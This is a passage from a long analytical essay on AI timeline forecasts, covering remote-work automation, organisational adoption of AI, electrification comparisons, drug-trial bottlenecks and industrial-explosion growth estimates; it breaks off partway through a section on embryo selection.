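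The slowdown accounts for most of the wait. Nvidia's revenue had to double about seven more times, and it was doubling roughly once a year. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate falls by 30% with each doubling, all seven take 26 years. If it falls by 20%, they take 15 years, and if it falls by 10%, less than ten. A mild slowdown would therefore delay full automation by only two or three years, which doesn't support Erdil's claim that any slowdown would lead to a forecast of several decades.

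His second argument concerns the computing power needed to run AI workers. Erdil estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10^21, or only as many as four million brains. He expects AI to need at least as much computing power as the people it replaces, because its advantage shrinks as tasks get closer to what brains evolved to do, a pattern called Moravec's paradox. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about a thousand times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at research on the web.

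That estimate is also consistent with earlier dates. If the stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent sales, it would match the computing power of all human brains combined by about 2033. Remote workers are a minority of the population, so AI could match them sooner. The slower growth in computing power described in the previous section would delay these dates, perhaps by many years, and Erdil's date in the mid-2040s depends on that slowdown.

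Erdil also argues that broad automation matters more than automated research. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of American labour productivity growth since 1988. Better equipment produced about half, and much of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job. The United States spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so AI companies should earn far more from automating ordinary work than from automating research.

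This is a good argument about where AI will earn money, but it is less persuasive about which jobs AI will take over first, because an AI company can benefit from research without selling it. OpenAI, for example, is rapidly increasing its use of AI coders in its own research. Erdil and Barnett predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could fully take over research. So far, AI has changed work inside AI companies much more than it has changed employment elsewhere, although it hasn't fully automated research either.

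Erdil and Barnett think broad automation could eventually make the economy grow ten times as fast as it does today. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between the two, Barnett says his forecasts are close to the earliest at Epoch AI and treats Erdil's as the latest. They agree on how AI would transform the economy but not on how soon it will gain the abilities it lacks. Erdil's dates also depend on the milestone. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his median for American growth above 5% a year as 2055–2060, at least a decade after the median he gave in 2025 for automated remote work.

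His more recent statements suggest he takes the explosion account more seriously. In 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, within ten years, AI software progress would become ten times as fast for at least a few months without much growth in computing power. In November 2026 he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion by the end of 2028. The two forecasts define the event differently, so their probabilities aren't directly comparable, but the 2026 definition is in some ways more demanding and its deadline is much earlier.

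### Remote work after the Remote Labor Index

Erdil's essays named several abilities that AI lacked for remote work: acting independently, handling images and other media, and keeping track of a long project. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests these abilities together. It gives AI agents real, paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

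In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is strong evidence against the view that AI would need decades to do complicated remote projects. If the odds of success kept rising at the same rate, the best score would pass 90% in about September 2027. But that extrapolation uses only two data points, and the last few projects may be much harder than the first.

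Under the bottleneck formula, if AI instantly completed 41.3% of the work and people did the rest, the same workforce would produce 1.7 times as much, which isn't yet a transformation. Someone also has to check which projects AI got right. If checking takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do each project, the gain falls to about 1.5 times. At a success rate of 90%, the same checking would halve the gain from 10 times to 5, so making AI reliably recognise its own failures could raise output as much as a large improvement in its success rate.

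In a freelance project, the client has also already decided what to order. Many employees spend much of their time finding out what needs doing, persuading colleagues and dealing with the consequences of earlier decisions. The index measures little of this, so AI could score 90% while people kept an important part of most remote jobs. But AI is improving quickly at the projects themselves, so anyone who thinks full automation of remote work is 15 or 20 years away now has to base that forecast mostly on these remaining tasks or on cost.

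### Robots and physical work

The Remote Labor Index contains no evidence about physical work. According to figures that Erdil cites, jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages. If AI instantly did all the remote work but no other work, the bottleneck formula would give a gain of only 1.85. If everyone moved into physical jobs, the gain would be about 2.4 at a σ of 0.3 and 4.9 at a σ of 0.61. A much larger expansion would need robots.

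Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people might still do for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or looking after a confused dementia patient at night. These jobs require touch in unpredictable surroundings, and some clients may want a person even if a machine could do the work. The GATE paper acknowledges that AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world, where training data is expensive to collect because it requires experiments.

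Better AI could help with control and design, but factories would still have to build the robots. Suppose manufacturers had a million robots capable of most manual work and doubled the number every year. There would be a billion robots after ten years. If robots helped build more robots and the number doubled every six months, it would take five years. Robot production could therefore add between several years and a decade to a forecast for the whole economy, even if the software were ready. It would add almost nothing to a forecast for remote work or AI research.

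### AI research as a shorter list of tasks

People who expect an explosion reply that AI doesn't need to master every task in the economy to start one. AI research consists of writing code, running experiments on computers, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. Automating these tasks might be enough, and the resulting AI could then work on robots, law and management.

Erdil and Barnett think this underestimates how broad a researcher's job is. They judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, including just one of the five most important. The others required things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and coordinating studies. This is good evidence that medicine will be hard to automate, but little evidence about AI research, whose experiments run in data centres. Their stronger point is that any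 researcher has to manage long, messy projects. AI has improved quickly at those, as its time horizons and freelance work show, but in this year's tests it still did badly when it had to come up with the research itself.

AI research involves fewer tasks than the whole economy, but the tasks AI can't do can still limit progress. Tadepalli applies the same kind of task model to AI research, with a σ of 0.61, almost the same as GATE's default for the economy. If AI did 90% of the research tasks and had unlimited chips to run on, human researchers could achieve at most about 370 times as much as before. In this model, an explosion can still happen before AI has fully automated research taste, as long as the part that needs people keeps shrinking quickly and AI keeps getting cheaper to run.

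The two main growth models can't be used to settle this dispute, because neither allows AI research to accelerate well before the rest of the economy. In Jones and Tonetti's model, research needs the same mix of tasks as everything else, so AI automates both at the same pace. GATE permits a rapid explosion in software only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year, and Potlogea and Ho regard this condition as ruling out such an explosion. The dates from both models therefore assume that the explosion account is wrong to expect AI research to accelerate first.

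If that account is right about the order, the growth models can still be used to calculate what happens next. Suppose an AI company reaches superintelligence in 2028. If it then automates 4% of the remaining human tasks in the economy each year, people will still be doing half of them in 2045. At 20% a year, half will be automated in about three years. Superintelligence would make the higher rate more plausible for work done at a computer, but for physical work it would also have to speed up the construction of robots and factories.

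## How fast organisations take up AI

Growth models often count a task as automated once AI can do it, but a firm still has to find a suitable product, learn when to trust it and change how its people work. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, institutions and daily life. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect it to be slow even if laboratories improve AI quickly, which is the main reason they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

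### Four stages with different speeds

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, separates inventing AI methods, building products and getting people to use them. It divides the last step into early adoption, in which individual users change their habits, and adaptation, in which whole organisations, industries and legal systems change. Narayanan's slides of the same title, based on the essay, give an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage.

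| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Uplift studies | Capable models can still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Users need time to learn, and safety concerns hold them back |
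| Adaptation | Products tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

A breakthrough in AI research directly speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan gave the example of business software in a 2025 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly. A software company now writes one program, and thousands of client firms adjust their work to fit it. If AI could write such programs from a prompt, it would make more sense to build a different one for each client or even each team. Narayanan thinks this change will take decades, largely regardless of how fast AI progresses.

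He also pointed out that about a year after reasoning models were released, less than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and less than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. People were slow to change their habits, as the theory predicts, but the better product no longer required them to.

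Institutions are harder to work around. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising it. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up steps that earlier software had already made fast and that were no longer causing delays. In legal services, competition can cancel out the gain, because neither side in a dispute is better off if both can produce more documents.

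### Electric motors in American factories

The main historical comparison in gradual-automation forecasts is electrification. Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the early 1880s, but by 1900 they supplied less than 5% of mechanical drive power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried the power to each machine. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts often found the savings disappointing.

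David and Wright (1999) explain in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that the large gains from electrification came when each machine got its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings with machines arranged in the order of the work. Workers could also change one department without shutting down the whole plant. For about three decades before 1919, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929, the difference was more than 5% a year.

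Electric motors also spread slowly. They supplied just over half of factory power in 1919. Devine (1983) estimates that they supplied about 78% in 1929, which was 45 years after their first use in a factory.

Poor imagination explains only part of the delay. Existing factories still worked, so replacing them wasn't worth the cost. Electricity became much cheaper only after about 1914, when large power stations and regional networks took over from small plants. Then mass immigration ended, and industrial wages rose 50–70% faster than prices within a decade, which gave factory owners more reason to save labour. AI has some advantages over electricity because it runs on computers that most firms already own and its price is falling quickly. Electrification is therefore good evidence that reorganisation produces much of the gain from a new technology, but weaker evidence that AI will take forty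 years.

### Fields where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for a lag of decades comes mainly from software that predicts what individual people will do. They compiled about fifty uses of such software, such as estimating the risk that someone will commit a crime or mistreat a child. In most cases, institutions still relied on simple, decades-old statistical formulas, and none used modern AI methods.

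Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is a major reason organisations take up AI slowly. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop because each round of testing on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last. Even good performance may not be enough for AI to replace workers quickly, as radiology suggests. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan's slides show forecasts of the profession growing for decades, and he doubts that this is because radiologists have some ability that AI lacks.

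AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that this evidence concerns an older kind of AI and the most cautious institutions. A hospital had to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to the hospital's systems and train staff to use it, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The figures are too far apart to measure the same thing, so neither is good evidence of how much doctors rely on AI.

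In early October 2026, 27.6% of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all businesses, according to US Census Bureau figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But a clinic counts as a user whether it uses AI to diagnose patients or only to type up notes. The lag that Narayanan and Kapoor describe seems real for decisions that institutions hand over to AI, but much smaller for work that a professional can check.

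### Their position in November 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said little about recursive self-improvement. They reasoned that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the AI system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design. They conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now pay much more attention to recursive self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they announce a research organisation whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. They cite the experiment described earlier, in which expert reviewers rejected research papers by AI agents. They still expect human and organisational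 change to limit the pace of social transformation more than AI's abilities do.

The essay criticises both people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. Kapoor and colleagues want to identify each bottleneck and then ask whether reform could ease it. This makes the forecast less definite, because the transition could take less time than electrification did if deliberate reform can speed up institutional change. The essay doesn't estimate how much less.

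### How many firms use AI, and for what

The Census Bureau sends its business survey to about 200,000 American firms every two weeks. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that its figures on AI use are easy to misread because the wording of the survey has changed. Until November 2025 the survey asked whether a firm had used AI in the past two weeks to produce goods or services. It now asks about use in any business function, including marketing and bookkeeping. Measured use jumped from about 10% to about 18%, mostly because of the new wording. Under that wording, use rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% eleven months later. The wording changed again on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so the next figures may not be comparable either.

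Other measures give much higher numbers, and Benaich (2026) explains why in *AI adoption in 2026*. The consultancy McKinsey surveys individuals worldwide, over a third of whom work at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. The payments company Ramp counts the businesses in its own data that paid for an AI product that month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes Ramp's result as more than half of "all businesses", which is too broad because the sample includes only Ramp's customers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*.

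| Source | Date | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, in Kent Applied | September 21 to October 4, 2026 | US businesses that used AI in any function in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, in Willison | Average of six surveys to October 4, 2026 | The same, for firms with at least 250 employees | 40.7% |
| Ramp, in Benaich | September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | 55.9% |
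| Yotzov and colleagues | Published February 2026 | Firms that actively use AI | 69% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May to June 2026 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
| McKinsey, in Benaich | May to June 2026 | Respondents who credit AI with some increase in operating profit | 37% |

Most firms that use AI haven't reorganised around it. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) summarises the answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the firms using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business to use it, and only 15% had built new workflows. About 18% of firms used AI at the time, so fewer than 3% of American businesses had built new workflows for it.

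AI's effects on employment and productivity have been correspondingly small so far. In the Census survey, 95.7% of firms said that AI hadn't changed their total employment in the past six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. Nine in ten of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Over the next three, they expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%. Both surveys predate most of the AI progress of 2026, so they may understate what firms could do with current systems.

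### Comparisons with earlier technologies

By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this means AI is spreading faster, because computers were expensive and most people used AI only occasionally. They cite an estimate that AI assisted with between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. Executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, or about 4% of a forty-hour week.

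*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues that search engines, social media and smartphones are better comparisons, and these spread in years rather than decades. This is only partly convincing, because people could use social media without their employers reorganising anything. The essay also objects that surveys of adults miss AI that runs inside company software. This objection is stronger, and it will matter more as agents do more of the work, because the hours a user spends with AI don't include the time an agent works unattended.

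The speeds are easier to compare using the odds of adoption, meaning the share that has adopted a technology divided by the share that hasn't. Electric motors supplied about 5% of factory power in 1900 and 78% in 1929, so the odds grew by about 16% a year. The odds that an American business uses AI grew at an annual rate of about 65% between November 2025 and October 2026. At that rate, going from 5% to 78% would take just over eight years instead of 29.

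Suppose AI can do most office work by 2028, and 5% of firms have reorganised around it by then. That share would reach 78% by 2057 at the speed of electrification, or by 2036 at the recent speed of AI use. The 2036 date is probably too early, since using AI once in two weeks is much easier than redesigning a business, but the 2057 date does not account for how quickly AI gets cheaper and how little equipment it needs. An IMF article (2025) also predicts, based on the experience with computers, that AI will affect productivity sooner than steam or electricity did, but it questions whether the gains will be as large as some enthusiasts predict.

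### Why an explosion might not wait for customers

People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that firms would need to reorganise much less for AI that can do a whole job than for AI used as a tool. AI Futures Project compares such AI to a paralegal, whom a lawyer can consult without redesigning the firm. Current data can't test this well, because few systems can yet do a whole job. The 64% of firms that changed nothing fitted AI into their existing work easily, but they have achieved little with it so far.

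There are some signs of deeper automation. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share reporting "a large number" of such tasks rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years. But these firms made up only about a tenth of AI users, or roughly 2% of all businesses.

AI Futures Project also expects the boldest adopters to determine how fast AI spreads. The history of electrification partly supports this, since fully electrified plants were often new ones. A new company designed around AI has no old workflows to replace, and it could take customers from slower rivals. This would work much better in software or accounting than in public schools and courts, where people can't easily switch to a faster competitor. These slower institutions still affect the date by which most of the economy has changed.

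The evidence of fast adoption is much stronger inside AI companies. They can use new models first, their staff are unusually good at using them, and they need little outside permission. As earlier sections described, Anthropic says that Claude writes most of the code it merges, and within six months OpenAI greatly increased the computing power it uses for AI coders. Adoption by ordinary firms therefore has almost no direct effect on when an Automated Coder or a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

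The laboratories still depend on customers, because they pay for the next generation of chips with revenue and with money from investors who expect more revenue. If most businesses kept seeing no effect from AI on their profits, investors would have less reason to finance larger data centres. This would mostly delay the later milestones.

Narayanan and Kapoor have another reason to think that laboratories can't advance quickly on their own. They argue that AI has already learned from most of the internet and now has to learn by doing, which requires people to use it. AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so AI's slow progress at driving reflects how inefficiently it learns from data, which research could fix. The example shows that faster learning is possible, but a teenager starts with more than a decade of experience in the physical world, and it is unclear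 how much of that experience AI could get inside a data centre.

### What the two sides agreed on, and what would separate them

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which writers from both sides set out their shared views. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans, and can do almost everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to spread gradually before strong AGI exists, as industries hand over tasks one by one. They think things wouldn't be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within a decade.

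The dispute is more about whether a laboratory can build strong AGI than about how fast firms adopt ordinary tools. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't do so just by making models larger. In their view, strong AGI depends on a system's environment as well as its design, and building it would require a long feedback loop with the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least fifty years.

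The two sides used to agree that strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, and that AI still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently in early 2029. By November 2026, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and the AI Futures Project had moved its forecasts much earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor have less to revise, because their case for slow change never depended on AI's abilities levelling off. New capabilities alone are therefore a poor test of their view, and they say a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of it.

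The joint article promised measures that would distinguish the two futures but didn't provide them. Its disagreements suggest what to look for.

| Observation | AI 2027's authors expect | Narayanan and Kapoor expect |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on the main coding and research benchmarks | Automated AI research is probably close | Software engineering may still be hard to automate |
| AI makes strange errors on simple errands, such as booking a flight | Developers fix this plausibly within five years and probably within ten | It takes much longer |
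| AI companies fully automate their own research | Progress accelerates dramatically | Something else, such as a lack of real-world data, limits progress |

Coding benchmarks do little to settle the disagreement, since both sides expected AI to master them by about 2027 or 2028. The last row is the most useful for dates. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is some evidence for AI 2027, but people still do part of Anthropic's research, and both sides expected some acceleration at this stage. A company fully automating its research would provide a clearer test. If the resulting AI quickly became good at law, management or running a business without years of practice in those fields, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades would be much weaker. If it kept improving at mathematics and code but still needed years of trial and error in each new industry, their forecast could still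 be right.

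## How fast biology and biotechnology can move

Even with superintelligent AI, medicine might still need years of trial and error, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. Forecasts of cures and longer lives therefore depend on the speed of biological processes, unlike forecasts of automated coding. In other arguments about dates, some forecasters cite fast-breeding organisms as evidence that an automated economy could double in weeks, and others expect embryo selection or brain implants to make people more intelligent.

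### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, made the best-known case for fast medical progress in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He predicts that it would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By the end of that period, most cancers would be gone, nearly every infectious disease would have a vaccine or treatment, and people might live to 150.

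The 5 to 10 years of the compressed century begin when powerful AI arrives, so the forecast's calendar dates depend on when that happens. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that powerful AI could be one or two years away or considerably further off. If it arrived at the start of 2028, the compressed century would end between 2033 and 2038.

Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks a much larger supply of talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them and many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene editor.

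The CRISPR example only partly supports Amodei's argument, because missing data caused part of the delay. Biologists recognised CRISPR as a bacterial immune system only in the 2000s, after they had sequenced enough viruses to find matching DNA. The argument works best for discoveries whose ingredients already exist, and nobody knows how many of those remain.

Amodei chose a tenfold speed-up rather than a hundredfold one because some experiments have to be done in sequence. If a discovery needs twenty animal studies in a row and each takes three months, it takes five years however clever the researchers are. But AI could run thousands of such projects in parallel, so he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, though very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one year.

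In a LessWrong discussion of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader objected that AI would probably keep improving well beyond the best humans. Amodei had anticipated this in a footnote. He expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit AI's effect on science.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of a century of progress in under a decade covers all technology and is based on estimates of research effort. In the model in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a century of progress in ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches human researchers, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but the projected growth is still about a thousand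 times that.

That margin is only reassuring if extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest it can, at least in part, because AI could reanalyse old data, simulate some experiments, and put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into designing the most useful experiments. But where researchers have to wait for patients to recover or die, even a thousand times more thinking won't shorten the wait.

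They also point out that their forecast is about average progress across fields. The world could get a century's worth of technology in a decade with no medical progress, if mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields advanced enough. Averaging makes the forecast more likely to come true but much less useful for predicting when there will be a cure for cancer.

### Steps that faster thinking can't shorten

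The table lists the main delays in developing a drug. The figures for human trials come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), and those for cells and animals come from Amodei.

| Step | Usual time | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells for an experiment | Days or weeks | – |
| An animal study | Months or more | – |
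| Phase 1 trial: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | About 70% |
| Phase 2 trial: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| Phase 3 trial: benefit and safety, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |
| FDA review | Varies; faster for drugs with large benefits | – |

The three phases of clinical trials together take about two to seven years, not counting the gaps between them. Suppose a drug needs five years of research followed by seven years of trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 7.5. Making the research instantaneous would save only another six months, because the trials are now the bottleneck.

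The delay is longer if the first drug fails, and most drugs do. By the FDA's figures, only 6–7% of the drugs that enter trials get through all three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.25 or 0.30). Companies can test many candidates at once, but sometimes they learn what was wrong with an idea only from a failed trial. The next table shows how long one attempt takes, and how long three take if each has to build on the last.

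| Research | Trials and approval | One attempt | Three attempts in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 36 years |
| 6 months | 7 years | 7.5 years | 22.5 years |
| 6 months | 3.5 years | 4 years | 12 years |
| 6 months | 1 year | 1.5 years | 4.5 years |

Amodei expects new treatments to need "a few tries", so his forecast depends heavily on much shorter trials. Three attempts wouldn't fit into ten years even if trials took half as long as they do in this example. The table somewhat overstates the time needed, because many drugs fail in phase 2 and their developers can start again sooner. But faster research wouldn't be enough without shorter trials.

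Amodei thinks a drug could get through the whole process in about a year. In his view, trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and distinguishing such a small benefit from chance takes a large study. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Trials of very effective drugs could therefore recruit patients faster and stop earlier.

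His main precedent is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19. He says regulators approved them in nine months, although this was an emergency authorisation rather than full approval. The vaccines show that the process can move very quickly when a treatment works well and governments care enough. But they were also unusually easy to test, because the virus was infecting so many people that researchers could compare vaccinated and unvaccinated groups within months. Researchers testing a drug to prevent Alzheimer's have to wait until some untreated participants develop the disease.

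Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei hopes researchers will find biomarkers, measurements that would show within months whether a drug is slowing ageing. They would first have to establish that a change in the biomarker leads to a longer life. Direct proof would take much longer still, since a person who is 70 today won't turn 150 until 2106. A forecast that AI will double the human lifespan by the late 2030s can therefore only mean that the treatments will exist by then.

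AI could also help by predicting more accurately which drugs will work in people. If drugs passed phase 2 twice as often, companies would need half as many candidates for each success and would waste less money. But each successful drug would still spend just as long in trials.

Once a drug is approved, adoption should be less of a problem than in most industries. Amodei notes that doctors and patients generally use new medicines that work.

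### The record of AI-discovered drugs so far

By October 2026 the FDA had not given full approval to any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, with a decision due in early 2027. Even if the FDA approves it, people will disagree about whether it counts, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for how much of the work AI must do.

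Trials of drugs developed with AI have had mixed results. In 2025 Insilico Medicine published a phase 2a trial of one such drug, rentosertib, which treats a lung-scarring disease. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost a little. The result is encouraging but far from conclusive, because the trial had only 71 participants. Another AI candidate failed at the same stage, and a developer dropped a third candidate in phase 1. In September 2026 the journalists Primack and Rychlewski (2026) concluded that *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

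This record is good evidence that AI hasn't transformed medicine yet, but poor evidence about what current AI can do, because the drugs now in late trials began with the much weaker AI of several years ago. If AI designs an excellent drug in December 2026 and trials and approval take seven years, patients won't get it until the end of 2033. Phase 2 trials, where two-thirds of drugs fail, will provide earlier evidence. If AI-designed drugs start passing phase 2 much more often than others, Amodei's forecast will be more credible, even before the FDA approves many of them.

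### From fruit flies to factories

Forecasters also use biology to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow. In an industrial explosion, robots build more robots, along with the factories and power plants they need, so industry can grow without needing more human workers. 80,000 Hours argues that the limit on growth depends on how quickly robots could build a complete set of solar panels, chip factories and more robots. Nobody knows the minimum time, but a fruit fly can produce another fly, with its own brain and body, in about a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from present-day manufacturing that output could double every few years or even months, and they cite the speed at which organisms reproduce as evidence that it might eventually double in days or weeks.

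Organisms show that physics allows complicated machines to copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence that factories could do the same. An industrial system has to start with rock, sand and air, whereas a fruit fly eats fruit and yeast. Other organisms have already done much of the difficult chemistry needed to make that food, and the fly's week of growth doesn't include the time they took.

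Algae are a fairer comparison because they build themselves from simple chemicals and sunlight, and the fastest double every couple of hours. But Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* (2026) that organisms like algae couldn't power a real economy because they can't generate electricity, maintain a large, stable structure or carry energy over long distances.

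A reader commenting on *The industrial explosion*, an earlier essay, suggested a way around this. Engineers could breed huge amounts of fast-growing, insect-like tissue and turn it into large biological robots, as a caterpillar turns into a butterfly. The robots would then build ordinary factories. Nobody has made anything like this, and developing it would take many rounds of slow biological experiments. It might speed up an industrial explosion that was already under way, but it seems a poor reason to expect one sooner.

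Binder bases his own estimates on industrial data instead. He starts with US government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others and what equipment it uses. He then calculates how fast the whole system could grow if robots and computers did all the work and the owners reinvested all the output. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), he estimates that the system could double in about a year with no new technology beyond the AI and robots. If people consumed half of the output, the system would double every 20 months.

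The economy can grow so fast in this calculation because robots pay for themselves quickly. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour worth $30 an hour earns back its cost in six weeks. Today, extra factories are of little use without extra people to staff them.

Energy sets one limit on this growth. If a power system takes T days to generate the energy needed to build a copy of itself, and all that energy goes into building copies, then:

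shortest doubling time = 0.69 × T

For present-day solar power, Binder calculates that T is about 1.6 years, which gives a doubling time of 13 months. He then designs the lightest solar power system he can, with panels of thin plastic film that last one year instead of 25. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, T falls to about ten days and the doubling time to about a week. After adding the factories and the delays in supplying and building them, he gets 16 days.

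So energy could double about as fast as the comparison with organisms suggests, although some of the technology isn't yet in large-scale use. But in a version of Binder's model with present-day methods, making energy free would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Binder thinks robots and chips could be harder to speed up than energy, since they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing.

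A reader argued that chip factories would be the main bottleneck. Binder was sceptical because chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but he said he hadn't looked at the question in detail. A new advanced chip factory now takes four to five years to build, so chip production seems the most doubtful part of the case for doubling in weeks.

Growth would also start slowly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects total output to take several years to double the first time, because today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machines that make them. Suppose AI can run robots well by the start of 2030 and the first doubling takes four years. If output then doubles every year, it reaches eight times its original level in 2036. If it instead doubles every two weeks, which is nearly biological speed, it reaches that level in early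 2034, less than two years sooner. A faster first doubling could bring that date forward by more.

Binder's calculation gives a maximum rate and assumes AI that can do all human work at a competitive cost. Someone who reposted Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder, remarked that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". This seems fair, because although Binder gives reasons to think that regulation and slow adoption would only delay the explosion, input-output tables can't be used to test those reasons.

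### Embryo selection and brain implants

In principle, people could speed up AI research by making researchers more intelligent. One method is embryo selection, in which parents using IVF test their embryos' DNA and choose the one with the best prediction for some trait. Amodei expects better screening to prevent most genetic diseases, but warns that when many genes affect a condition, selecting against it may also select against good traits. The same problem applies to intelligence, which also involves many genes.

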